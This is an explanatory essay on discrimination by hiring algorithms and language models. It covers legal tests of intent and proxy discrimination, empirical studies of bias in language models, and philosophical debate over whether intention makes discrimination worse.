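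On this view, a court should find out why the employer trained the model on its own past decisions and included college names. If a manager included the names to keep women out, that is disparate treatment. If the team fed in whole résumés because it was easy, nobody intended to discriminate, and the applicant can only bring a disparate impact claim. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest a check for tampering. An outside expert uses the same data to train a new screener to predict the same outcome, and if it is much more accurate, somebody may have interfered with the original.

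Nachbar thinks this problem is familiar to courts. A company's written policy has no mind either, and the clerk who applies it may have no opinion about it, but judges have long had to infer the purpose behind such policies.

This approach keeps the ordinary meaning of "intent", but it has trouble with unconscious bias. Suppose the old decisions came from a recruiter who undervalued women's colleges without noticing. According to Páez, some lawyers read Title VII's phrase "motivating factor" as covering unconscious prejudice. If they are right, a rejected applicant could have won a case against the employer while the recruiter worked there. Now suppose he retires and the employer replaces him with a model trained on his decisions. Women from those colleges still lose interviews for the same reason, but a prejudiced person no longer makes the decision.

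Even Kleinberg and colleagues don't always require a bad motive. They say an algorithm might be engaging in disparate treatment if it uses race or sex and disadvantages a protected group, even if it uses the trait only because that improves its predictions. Much therefore depends on whether using the name of a women's college counts as using sex.

### Direct discrimination without a motive

European and British lawyers have an easier route, because a discrimination claim there can succeed without proof of intent. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, the council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mrs James got in free and Mr James had to pay, though both were 61. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because the council's subjective reason mattered more than the effect of its policy, according to a summary of the case. The House of Lords,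 then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision in 1990. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, it held that the council's intention, motive and purpose were all irrelevant, and that the question was whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex.

Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that some common forms of algorithmic bias might be direct discrimination, which an employer usually cannot defend as justified. Most lawyers who write about biased algorithms treat them as a problem of indirect discrimination, which an employer may be able to justify.

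Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, discusses nearly the same case as that of the women's colleges. If an employer's paper scoring system deducts five points from anyone who attended a girls' school, the employer is liable for direct discrimination, whatever the person adding up the points was thinking. She argues that replacing that person with software should not change the employer's liability. The answer can also depend on the wording of the statute. The European directives provide that there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination", without mentioning a discriminator. Australian law requires a "person" to engage in the discriminatory treatment, and one scholar has suggested that software acting alone cannot meet that requirement.

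Kelly-Lyth distinguishes two kinds of direct discrimination. In one, the criterion is inherently discriminatory, as when an employer turns away pregnant women. In the other, which she calls subjective, a protected trait influences the decision-maker, consciously or not. She and her co-authors argue that a model which has learned a preference from biased human decisions is equivalent to a person with an implicit bias, and that the law should treat it the same way. That would solve the problem of the retired recruiter. But judges developed subjective discrimination for human minds, and they have mostly relied on intuition about the facts. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, concede that this case law contains no clear test for machines, and concentrate on inherently discriminatory criteria.

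They propose two requirements. The first is proxy capacity, which means the criterion has an "inextricable link" to the protected trait. British courts have required an exact correspondence, in which everyone the criterion disadvantages has the trait, although many people with the trait may be unaffected. At the swimming pool, only men were disadvantaged, and it didn't matter that men over 65 swam free. Attendance at a college that has only ever admitted women passes this test, because everyone who loses the ten points is a woman.

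Small changes to the facts can break the correspondence between a college's name and an applicant's sex. If one of the colleges began admitting men in 1990, its name no longer identifies only women, though its name combined with an earlier graduation date still does. Weerts and colleagues call such a combination a complex proxy, and say it is not yet known how complicated a combination the courts will accept. The word "women's", which Amazon's tool also penalised, fails the British test because a man who coached a women's football team would have it on his résumé.

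The Court of Justice of the European Union has been more flexible. It decided that a workplace ban on conspicuous, large signs of political, philosophical or religious belief could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. The ban would also disadvantage people who wear large political badges, so it did not correspond exactly to religion.

A developer who searches for inextricable links can easily miss one. Weerts and colleagues measured how much each feature in a set of American census records reveals about a person's sex, on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest score, for a person's relationship to the householder, was only 0.271, even though virtually everyone recorded as "husband" was male and virtually everyone recorded as "wife" was female. A women's college would be even harder to spot, because its graduates might be 1% of all applicants and would barely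 affect a score averaged over everyone. The developer has to check each college separately.

The second requirement is proxy use. The criterion must have significantly influenced the result, so it isn't enough that sex was in the background. Weerts and colleagues describe a British case in which an employee lost her job after her relationship with a manager broke down. She argued that none of this would have happened if she had been a man. The tribunal rejected her claim of sex discrimination because the breakup was the reason for her dismissal. Proxy use is much easier to prove for the hiring model, since an expert can replace the name of the college, run the model again and see the score rise by the ten points it had lost.

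### But-for reasoning in American law

American law has a similar test. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender violates Title VII. Justice Neil Gorsuch described but-for reasoning as changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the result changes, as quoted in the National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock*. If an employer fires a man who is attracted to men but would have kept a woman who is attracted to men, the man's sex made the difference. According to the decision's official summary, the employer's name for its practice and any other motives it might have are irrelevant.

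This sounds like the swimming pool case, but there are two obstacles to applying it to the hiring model.

The Court kept the intent requirement in Bostock. Its rule, quoted in OnLabor's *Opinion Summary Bostock v Clayton County*, covers an employer that "intentionally fires" someone partly because of sex. The employers in Bostock knew what they were reacting to, while the employer with the hiring model doesn't know about the deduction. Bostock makes an employer's further motives irrelevant, but it doesn't clearly extend that to ignorance.

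The other obstacle is deciding what else changes when sex does. Suppose we change only the applicant's sex and keep the rest of her résumé. The model also takes ten points off the score of a man with a degree from a women's college, so by this test her sex made no difference. If we instead let the college change along with the sex, he has a degree from somewhere else and loses no points. The House of Lords took the second approach for Mr James, comparing him with a woman of 61 and letting her pension status follow from her sex. If it had held pension status fixed, he would have lost. We can change one thing at a time only once we have decided whether being a woman and having attended a women's college are two things or one, which is the same disagreement about causal models of sex.

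The applicant therefore has a good case in Europe and an uncertain one in the United States.

Some accounts hold that direct discrimination depends on a decision-maker's reasons. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, define it as treating someone adversely while regarding their protected trait as a factor in favour of doing so. A model with an input for sex and a negative weight on "female" arguably fits this definition, if "regarding" is read loosely. A model that uses college names but has no input for sex fits it much less well.

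### Proxies that work because of the trait

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, assume that an AI cannot intentionally discriminate independently of any human. They look instead at why a feature is useful, and call a neutral practice proxy discrimination if it is useful at least partly because of its disparate impact on a protected group.

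Prince and Schwarcz's main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to come from families with the variants, so the model discriminates by proxy on genetic information. Most of the customers charged more are also Black, but Prince and Schwarcz don't count this as proxy discrimination by race, because race probably isn't what makes membership predictive. One can check whether a feature is a proxy for a protected trait by adding the trait to the model and seeing whether the feature still helps to predict the outcome.

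The hiring model is an example. The table gives the share of applicants who got an interview under two possible histories of the employer's decisions. Half of the applicants from mixed colleges are men.

| | History 1: recruiters were prejudiced against women | History 2: the women's colleges taught no programming |
|---|---|---|
| Men from mixed colleges | 30% | 20% |
| Women from mixed colleges | 10% | 20% |
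| Everyone from mixed colleges | 20% | 20% |
| Graduates of the women's colleges | 10% | 10% |

A model without information about sex finds 20% for mixed colleges and 10% for women's colleges in both histories, so it makes the same deduction in each. If we add sex, the college no longer predicts anything in history 1, because graduates of the women's colleges did exactly as well as other women. The college had only been standing in for sex. In history 2, they did worse than other women, so the deduction remains. That may still lead to a disparate impact claim, but it isn't proxy discrimination by sex.

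Prince and Schwarcz worry mainly about traits that predict a legitimate outcome in accurate data when no better measure is available. They argue that proxy discrimination by AI is virtually inevitable in these cases. If the developer removes the obvious proxies, the trained model will rely on less obvious ones. For example, if an employer deletes the names of colleges, its model may instead penalise applicants for a sport or student society. The risk is greatest when the trait causes the outcome, as a gene can cause an illness. It is lowest when the trait stands in for something the developer could measure, such as a qualification, because better data can then replace the proxy.

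This theory gives the most satisfying explanation of what went wrong in history 1, and it applies even to a system without a mind. But it helps the applicant less in court. Prince and Schwarcz classify unintentional proxy discrimination as disparate impact, so the employer can still try to justify it. The test also requires data on sex, which the employer may have avoided collecting. And real features are often predictive for several reasons at once. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on a feature's proxy power as courts and developers learn more, though any cap would be somewhat arbitrary.

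### Keeping the model after an audit

Suppose the employer now audits its model, learns that it shortlists 10% of graduates of the women's colleges and 20% of everyone else, and keeps using it. The software still has no intentions, but the people in charge can no longer say they didn't know about the disparity.

What they intend depends on why they kept the model. They might have written any of three memos:

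- "The gap is unfortunate, but retraining would delay hiring by six months." This is foresight. They expect the harm and accept it as the price of something else.
- "The vendor has offered a free fix and two applicants have complained. No action needed." This is close to deliberate indifference, which means knowing about a harm and making no reasonable response to it.
- "Keep it. We have enough women in that department." This is purpose.

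American courts apply the deliberate indifference standard mostly in particular settings, such as schools that receive federal money. In Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education (1999), the Supreme Court allowed damages against a school district for one pupil's harassment of another, but only if the district knew about serious harassment and its response was clearly unreasonable. The standard requires more than awareness but less than a wish to cause harm. It is not the general test for whether a policy is unconstitutional.

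That test is purpose, as Feeney's case against the veterans' preference established. The first memo describes a decision made "in spite of" the harm to women, so if the employer is a city police department, which the Constitution binds, the decision would usually survive a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court had a practical reason for this strict test. Officials can foresee that almost any tax, benefit or licensing rule will burden some groups more than others, and in Washington v. Davis the Court feared that a rule based on effects would put a great many such laws in doubt.

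Other parts of the law define intent more broadly. Páez cites the standard American definition for civil wrongs such as battery, under which people intend a result if they want it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. By that definition, the police department intends to reject more women once it reads the audit and decides to carry on. The same memo is therefore proof of intent in one area of law and not in another, even though everyone agrees about what the officials were thinking.

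Foresight can still be evidence of purpose, especially if the excuse for doing nothing is weak. A case study of a food delivery platform's ranking algorithm describes an Italian court case about riders who lost ranking points when they missed shifts. The company already ran a simulation to protect riders from losing points if they had an accident at work or the app failed. The court concluded that ignoring certain other reasons for absence was a deliberate design choice, not a technical limitation. That rules out the technical excuse, but it doesn't show that the company wanted to hurt the riders whose reasons it ignored.

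For a private employer under Title VII, much may depend on what it learned from the audit. If the audit only compared shortlisting rates, the employer knows only about an effect. A more thorough audit might uncover the ten-point deduction and, by adding sex to the model, show that the college was predictive only because it stood in for sex. An employer that keeps the model after that knows that its rule treats these women worse because they are women. Its position is close to that of the employer in Manhart, which knowingly charged women more for their pensions.

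Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins (1993), which Prince and Schwarcz discuss, suggests the same conclusion. An employee said that his company had fired him because his pension was about to vest. The Supreme Court held that this was not in itself age discrimination, because years of service and age are different. It added that the case would be different if an employer targeted people with a certain pension status because it assumed they were likely to be older. An employer that keeps the college deduction because it expects women to leave sooner seems to be doing the equivalent. It is less clear whether an employer that simply leaves the deduction in place has "targeted" anyone.

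Páez explores treating algorithmic discrimination as negligence instead. The applicant would have to show that the employer failed to take due care and that the discriminatory effect was reasonably foreseeable. Foreseeability is hard to prove when the model is opaque, but easy if an audit found the disparity.

### Changing only a name or a dialect

Employers can now give résumés to a general-purpose language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of writing how to produce text. Nobody trained it on that employer's decisions, and its developers have usually tried to make it unbiased. Researchers test these models by changing one detail, such as a name, and comparing the outputs.

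Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, did this with African American English (AAE). They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects:

1. They collected short texts in AAE and in standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning. One pair was roughly "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".
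2. They put each text into a prompt about the person who said it, without mentioning race.
3. They measured how likely the model was to continue with particular adjectives, jobs or court verdicts.

The researchers tested five families of models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the models linked to speakers of African American English (AAE) were more negative than any stereotypes of Black Americans recorded in psychology experiments since the 1930s. Yet when the prompts mentioned Black people openly, the adjectives were much more positive. The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time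 for AAE and 22.8% for standard English.

These results don't predict what a real court would do, since nobody decides guilt from one unrelated sentence. The dialect can have more influence when a prompt contains no relevant evidence. The contrast between the open and hidden tests is more informative. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more polite and helpful, improved what the models said about Black people but did not reduce the prejudice against the dialect.

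Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They studied eight models that showed little bias on standard tests. In one experiment, adapted from a psychological test of implicit bias, each model paired words from a list with one of two group names, such as "black" and "white". In another, the models chose between two people for different roles. Across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, the models often followed the stereotype. A model can thus give unbiased answers to direct questions about a stereotype and still reproduce it in tasks that don't mention it.

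Hiring experiments don't consistently show that large language models prefer white men when they read résumés. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men got lower ones. These differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by an estimated one to three percentage points. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) gave 22 models pairs of résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. Adding pronouns next to a candidate's name slightly raised that candidate's chances of being picked.

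Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that telling a model not to discriminate seemed to work in simple tests. But when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared. These gaps favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones, whereas An and colleagues found the opposite for Black men. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the models and the prompts, and the sizes of the gaps are probably out of date because developers have replaced most of these models.

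In an experiment that resembles the case of the women's colleges, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and left only subtle clues to race, such as the candidate's college. The bias persisted, and the models' written reasoning did not reveal it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. Their software proposes features that might affect a decision, creates versions of an application with and without each one, and flags a feature if it changes the decisions but the model does not cite it as a reason. On hiring, loan and university admissions tasks, the software flagged race and gender, as well as features the researchers had not specified in advance, such as fluency in Spanish.

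### Cause is easier to prove than intent

Name swaps prove causation in language models, as they do in experiments on employers. The proof is stronger for models because, unlike a human recruiter, a model can read the same résumé a thousand times without remembering it. *How I Would have been Differently Treated* (Loi, Nappo and Viganò, 2023) argues that a counterfactual difference of roughly this kind is necessary for discrimination. For anyone who agrees with the House of Lords that motive is irrelevant, a name-swap result nearly settles the question.

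It shows very little about motive. The models Rozado tested also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt. Position caused those decisions just as surely as gender caused others, but nobody would say the models disliked the second candidate.

Passing such a test does not rule out discrimination, because changing "Mary" to "Mark" on a résumé would not reveal the hiring model's deduction for women's colleges. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* that most empirical research on discrimination has this flaw. It tries to estimate the effect of race itself, so it misses bias in decisions that are formally race-blind. Jung and colleagues prefer to measure whether similarly qualified people from different groups get different results.

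The reasons missing from a model's explanations are harder to interpret. A recruiter who rejects a woman for her sex and writes "poor communication skills" is lying or fooling himself. A language model's explanation is more text from the same process that produced the decision, and it may misdescribe that process without anything resembling a lie. Still, the omission proves that an employer can't check for discrimination by reading the explanations.

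Stronger evidence comes from inside the model, where Karvonen and Marks located patterns of activity that corresponded to race and gender. When they neutralised those patterns, the gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. This suggests that information about race and gender contributed to the decisions, even where the prompt contained only indirect clues. The result is good evidence of proxy use and strengthens the comparison with a recruiter's unconscious bias. Anyone who thinks only people can have intent will still need to know what the developer and the employer had learned about the model before deploying it.

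## Does intention make discrimination morally worse?

Most people would say that an employer who rejects Black applicants out of contempt does something worse than one who rejects them by accident. Philosophers disagree about whether that is true, and about what the contempt makes worse. The law can't settle the disagreement, because legislators may have good reasons to forbid an innocent act or to tolerate an immoral one.

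Two cases can help compare the competing views. Twenty Black applicants apply to the same two companies for a job that all of them could do well, and both companies reject all twenty with the same polite letter. At one company, a manager who despises Black people reads the applications and rejects them. The other company uses a hiring model, which rejects the applicants because none of them took advanced mathematics at school. Their schools didn't offer it because the state had underfunded Black schools for decades, but the applicants have since learned what they need at work. The model learned the pattern from data on past employees, nearly all of whom went to better schools. Its engineers wish nobody ill and never gave it anyone's race, but they also never compared its results by race.

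### Wrongs in the decision-maker's mind

Perhaps discrimination is wrong because of attitudes like the manager's. Arneson (2006), in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, argues that it is wrong in itself when someone treats a person differently because of unwarranted hostility or prejudice towards people of that type. Prejudice covers more than hatred. A belief is prejudiced if the person formed it in a culpably careless way, even if it happens to be true. So an employer who has nothing against Korean Americans, but lazily absorbs a low opinion of them from the culture around him and acts on it, discriminates wrongfully. (Arneson works this out for people who think of morality in terms of rights and duties, which is not the theory he ultimately accepts.)

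On this account, the manager clearly acts wrongly but the engineers don't, since they feel no hostility towards Black applicants and never formed any belief about them. Arneson accepts this result, writing that "disparate impact per se is morally inconsequential". He argues that any policy will favour some groups over others, including people born in pink hospitals, and that skin colour in itself matters no more than the colour of a hospital.

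Arneson still thinks the harm matters. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a city can become sharply segregated even if nobody minds neighbours of another race, as long as nobody wants to be in the local minority. Arneson imagines that this cuts poor Black children off from richer, better-educated neighbours. The law may then step in although no household did anything wrong, but it would have just as much reason to help children of any other race in the same position.

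The account is hardest to accept in one of Arneson's own examples. In a society with a racial caste system, an unprejudiced employer refuses to give skilled jobs to Black workers because this makes his customers more loyal. Arneson says the employer acts wrongly by helping to maintain a system that other people's prejudice created. But if nobody were prejudiced, and every employer excluded Black workers just because each gained from the arrangement, Arneson says they would be exploiting Black workers unfairly, much as a cartel does, and not wrongfully discriminating against them. This is consistent, but the definition of wrongful discrimination seems too narrow if it leaves out the exclusion of a whole race from skilled work.

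Alexander (1992), in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong*, attributed the wrong of discrimination to a false judgement that the victim has less moral worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Suppose that animals matter as much as people, and that two scientists carry out the same painful experiments on them. One believes that animals matter less, while the other knows that they don't and does the experiments anyway. The false belief doesn't seem to make the experiments any more disrespectful. If anything, the scientist who knows better is worse. Alexander (2016), in *Is Wrongful Discrimination Really Wrong?*, reviewed the explanations that philosophers had offered, including his own, and found none of them persuasive.

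In *Discrimination and Disrespect*, Eidelson (2015) answers the puzzle about the scientists by looking at how people deliberate. On his view, respecting someone as an equal means trying to find out what her interests are and giving them the same weight as anyone else's, unless there is a good reason not to. Both scientists fail to do this, and the one who knows better also shows contempt for a truth he accepts. People can therefore disrespect women by discounting their interests, even without hating them or thinking them inferior.

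Respect also includes treating people as individuals. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that this requires giving due weight to what people have made of their own lives, but doesn't rule out generalisations. This is a problem for the engineers, because a model that relies on school courses leaves out everything the twenty applicants have learned since. But it leaves this out for white applicants too, so this complaint isn't about race.

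Whether the engineers failed to treat the applicants as equals depends on why they never compared the results. If they would have checked had they thought white applicants were at risk, they gave Black applicants' interests too little weight, which is wrong on Eidelson's account. If they took every reasonable precaution and still missed the problem, nobody showed disrespect. This fits how we usually judge people, but it is less satisfying for the twenty applicants, who can't tell whether they have suffered this wrong without finding out what the engineers were thinking.

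### Wrongs that need no bad intention

The applicants might care more about what the manager's decision expresses than about what he thinks. Deborah Hellman, a law professor, developed this idea in her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, she thinks discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, meaning that someone with power over them treats them in a way that expresses that they are worth less. An act's meaning depends on history and convention, as a word's does, and not on what the person intended. Firing a woman because of the number of syllables in her surname is arbitrary, but it doesn't demean her, because there is no history of using syllable counts to oppress people.

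The manager's practice demeans the twenty applicants even though his polite letter hides it. A mathematics requirement doesn't have the same history, so the model's rejections probably don't demean anyone. But if the engineers had included race to make the predictions more accurate, and the model had lowered applicants' scores for being Black, that would have been demeaning however good the engineers' intentions. Hellman's account therefore explains why even a well-meant racial rule can be wrong, but it gives little reason to object to a neutral rule that excludes the same people.

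Critics doubt that an act's conventional meaning matters morally on its own. Suppose a tourist unknowingly uses a local slur. If the slur hurts nobody and the tourist couldn't have known better, it is hard to see anything wrong with using it. If it does hurt someone, or the tourist should have known better, harm or carelessness seems to explain the wrong. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni replies that some harms exist only because of what an act means. For example, a woman fired because of her sex may find it harder to value her identity as a woman. This reply is plausible, but it defends the importance of meaning by tying it to harm.

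Lippert-Rasmussen thinks harm is what makes discrimination wrong. On his account, a harm counts more if it falls on people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, and we should also count the combined effect of many small acts on a group. The manager and the model are then about equally wrong, because the same twenty people lose the same kind of job. (The manager's rejections would be worse if the applicants learned his reasons and felt humiliated.) The model may even do more harm, since the manager can keep people out of only one company, while a vendor could sell the model to fifty.

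This account gives the most weight to unintended discrimination, but it doesn't easily explain what is wrong with malicious discrimination that does no harm. Suppose a man fires a woman because he dislikes women. She soon finds a better-paid job, believes his story that her work was poor, and isn't upset by it. Nobody ever learns the truth, and women in general are no worse off. The firing still seems wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen can say that the man has a bad character although his act was permissible. Arneson has suggested instead that we should follow a rule against discrimination even when breaking it would be harmless, because people who decide case by case will too often get it wrong. That explains why the man should have followed the rule, but it makes the wrongness of the firing depend on what usually happens to other women, when he seems to have wronged this one.

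Moreau (2020), in *Faces of Inequality*, doesn't think that there is only one explanation. She argues that discrimination is wrong when it fails to treat people as equals, which can happen in three ways:

- It can keep a group in a lower social position, with less power and less respect than others.
- It can take away deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide how to live without always having to count a trait such as one's race as a cost.
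- It can deny people a basic good, something they need in order to be full members of their society and for others to see them as such.

The manager does at least the first two. The model may also help to keep Black people in a lower position. Moreau points out that seemingly neutral arrangements often suit the lives of a dominant group, and a hiring rule based on courses found mainly in white schools is an example. If enough employers used the model, it could deny the twenty applicants decent work, a basic good. Its effect on deliberative freedom is less clear, because the applicants don't know that race played a part in their rejection. After enough unexplained rejections, though, they might wonder whether to change the names on their applications.

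Some critics, including Hellman, argue that Moreau's list reduces to social position, because having one's race constantly in mind mainly burdens people whom society treats as inferior. Whether or not they are right, the list explains how the manager and the model can both wrong the applicants, but not whether the manager's intention makes his act worse.

### Can a bad motive make a permissible act wrong?

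The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that a person's motives don't affect whether an act is permissible. Arneson illustrates her view with a man who gives his wife what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only medicine that can save her life. Giving it to her was right, but he is still to blame for trying to kill her.

T. M. Scanlon defended a similar view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He thought that a person's reasons for acting usually don't determine whether the act is permissible, but do affect how much blame the person deserves and the act's meaning, which is its significance for the people involved. Someone who rescues a drowning swimmer only for the reward has done something permissible, though the swimmer may reasonably think less of the rescuer. Scanlon's general view suggests that the manager's contempt gives the twenty applicants good reason to resent him, but doesn't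 by itself make his rejections impermissible.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Scanlon made an exception for discrimination. Employers may turn people down for many reasons, but a bad reason can make the rejection impermissible.

Arneson reaches the same conclusion by pointing out that Thomson's examples involve acts that people have strong reasons to perform. The wife needs the medicine, for example, but most acts aren't backed by such strong reasons. A boy with a large ice cream may keep it to himself, but it is wrong for him to refuse his little brother a lick out of spite. Likewise, Arneson thinks the owner of a doughnut shop may choose staff on a whim, since the best applicant has no right to the job, but may not pass over a qualified Hispanic woman because he despises Hispanic people or women.

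The encyclopedia describes a recent proposal by Garrett Cullity and Daniel Wodak for why discrimination should be an exception. They argue that contempt for a marginalised group is part of what gives the group its low standing, so a person who acts on that contempt contributes to that low standing. This would explain why the manager's motive matters more than the spite of someone who dislikes people with large earlobes.

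How much the motive adds depends on what employers owe applicants. If Arneson is right about the doughnut shop, the manager could permissibly have rejected the twenty applicants on a whim, and only his contempt makes the decision wrong. But if every applicant has a right to fair consideration, rejecting them on a whim would also have wronged them. That right would also give applicants a complaint against an employer who uses a model carelessly.

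### Aiming at harm and foreseeing it

Scanlon's general view conflicts with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as an end, or as a means to an end, is morally worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Under the doctrine, a foreseen harmful side effect can be permissible if the intended good outweighs it. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction when it upheld the veterans' preference in Feeney's case.

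In *The Moral Seriousness of Indirect Discrimination*, Moreau argues that the doctrine of double effect cannot show that direct discrimination is generally worse than indirect discrimination. One reason is that most people who discriminate directly don't aim to harm anyone. Employers who preferred young men to young women wanted to keep their staff, and feared that the women would become pregnant and leave. Some youth clubs have set separate opening hours for Black and Latino members because they wanted to help. Both the employers and the clubs deliberately treated people differently by sex or race, but they weren't trying to hurt them.

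Moreau also points out that the doctrine excuses a side effect only if the benefit outweighs it. An employer who keeps a biased test when an equally good and less biased one is available can't meet that condition, because the extra harm achieves nothing. She also notes that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's version of the doctrine always forbids aiming at harm but sometimes allows foreseen harm. This leaves open how bad it is to cause a foreseen harm when it isn't allowed.

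These are good objections to equating direct discrimination with malice, but they don't show that malice makes no difference. Suppose a consultant offers each company a free change to its procedure that would give the twenty applicants a fair chance. The engineers would accept, because they never wanted to reject these people. The manager would refuse, or look for another way to keep them out. Anyone who deals with him in future has good reason to treat him differently from the engineers.

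The doctrine doesn't apply to the engineers, because they neither intended nor foresaw the harm. But their distance from the harm doesn't excuse them. As Moreau observes, someone who carelessly leaves a broken bottle on a beach is to blame if it washes up years later and cuts a child's foot. Likewise, an engineer who should have taken more care may be to blame for a rejection that happens years after the model was trained, at a company the engineer has never heard of.

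### Negligence

Negligence lies between malice and accident. Negligent people don't want to cause harm and may not realise they are causing it, but they would have avoided it if they had taken reasonable care. In law, negligence usually means creating an unreasonable risk. Moreau uses the term more broadly, to mean failing to take other people's interests as seriously as one should, and then failing to act as someone who took them seriously enough would have. She thinks both direct and indirect discrimination involve this failure.

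One of Moreau's examples is the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which in the late 1980s still required every officer to wear a Stetson hat with the dress uniform, so Sikhs who wore turbans couldn't join. Nothing suggests the force adopted the rule to keep Sikhs out, and there were probably few Sikhs in Canada when the rule began. But even after Sikhs told the force about the problem, it put the traditional uniform ahead of their chance to become officers. Moreau compares this with a soccer federation in Quebec that explicitly banned turbans. The public condemned the federation much more harshly, but she thinks both organisations failed to treat Sikhs as equals.

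She describes three ways an employer might keep using a biased test. It might know about a better test but be too lazy or stingy to switch. It might suspect a better one exists and avoid finding out. Or it might never have wondered how minority employees do on the test, because it doesn't think of them as people who get promoted. The engineers most resemble this last employer if it never occurred to them that the model might reject capable Black applicants.

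Moreau's account is convincing when people take less care over one group than over others, but less so when they are careless about everybody. A company that never tests its model on anyone shows no special disregard for Black applicants, even if they suffer most from its mistakes. We can still call the company negligent in the ordinary sense, because it took an unreasonable risk with people's livelihoods, but it isn't obvious that it failed to see Black people as equals.

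A company may do everything it reasonably can and still miss the problem. In American and British law, taking reasonable care is no defence to a claim of indirect discrimination, so the claim looks more like strict liability, or liability without fault. Moreau replies that such laws also aim to improve the position of disadvantaged groups, and that a defence of reasonable care would get in the way of that. She also doubts that many of the employers in actual cases were blameless. In machine learning, whether a company is to blame will depend on how easy the problem was to find, especially for a company with no records of race.

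### Wrong acts, blame and repair

People who argue about whether intention matters are often answering different questions, such as whether an act was wrong, how much blame someone deserves for it, or who has to put things right. The table gives one reasonable set of answers for the manager and for three versions of the engineers' behaviour.

| What happened | Was the rejection wrong? | How much blame? | What does the company owe? |
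|---|---|---|---|
| The manager acts out of contempt | Yes | A great deal | A fair hearing, an apology and probably compensation |
| The engineers see the gap and ignore a free fix | Yes, on most accounts | A lot, because they knew | The same |
| The engineers never check, though checking would be easy | Probably | Some, depending on why they didn't check | A fair hearing and perhaps compensation |
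| The engineers check carefully and miss the problem | Yes if harm is enough, no if disrespect is necessary | None | At least a fair hearing once the company finds out |

Intention matters most for blame, though it can also make an otherwise permissible act wrong, as Arneson argues. It matters least for repair, because the twenty applicants need a fair hearing just as much if the engineers were careful, and the company can give them one.

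A company may owe applicants compensation even if it did nothing wrong. *Explaining Compensatory Duties* (2010) argues that a duty to compensate need not come from breaking a duty not to harm. For some kinds of harm, we may have a duty either to avoid causing it or to make up for it afterwards. The model can't owe anybody anything, but a company that chose to use it and saved money by doing so is a natural candidate for such a duty. The state that underfunded the schools also owes the applicants something, though they may have little hope of getting it.

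### Is an accident discrimination at all?

Someone who thinks the model wronged the applicants may still hesitate to call what happened discrimination. Philosophers commonly define discrimination as disadvantaging someone "because of" a trait. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some take this to mean that the trait was one of the decision-maker's reasons, which is true of the manager but not of the engineers. Others take it to mean that the trait helps explain the disadvantage. On this second reading, the model discriminates too, because the applicants' race explains which schools they went to, and their schools explain why they were turned down.

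Eidelson objects that the explanatory reading covers far too much. If a state fails to increase funding for its middle schools, children from disadvantaged groups will suffer most, but he thinks it would be strange to call this discrimination. The reading also puts accidents on a level with hatred, which most people think of as the central case of discrimination. Eidelson thinks unintended disadvantages aren't discrimination in the ordinary moral sense, but that there can still be good reasons for laws against them.

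One reply is to narrow the definition. Many philosophers count an unintended disadvantage as indirect discrimination only if it can be traced to earlier direct discrimination against the group. The model meets this condition because the state discriminated against Black schools. A failure to fund schools would also meet it in places where officials once denied those schools money because of their pupils' race, but there it no longer seems strange to call a refusal to repair the damage discriminatory.

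The point about central cases isn't decisive either, since manslaughter is homicide even though murder is the central case. In *Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Cossette-Lefebvre (2020) defends indirect discrimination as a distinct kind of act.

A more cynical reply, which the encyclopedia attributes to John Gardner and Jeremy Waldron, is that the label is useful even if it isn't strictly accurate. People strongly disapprove of discrimination, so they are more likely to support and obey a law that uses the word. But calling something discrimination also accuses the people responsible for it, and engineers who took every reasonable care would have good reason to resent being put in the same category as the manager.

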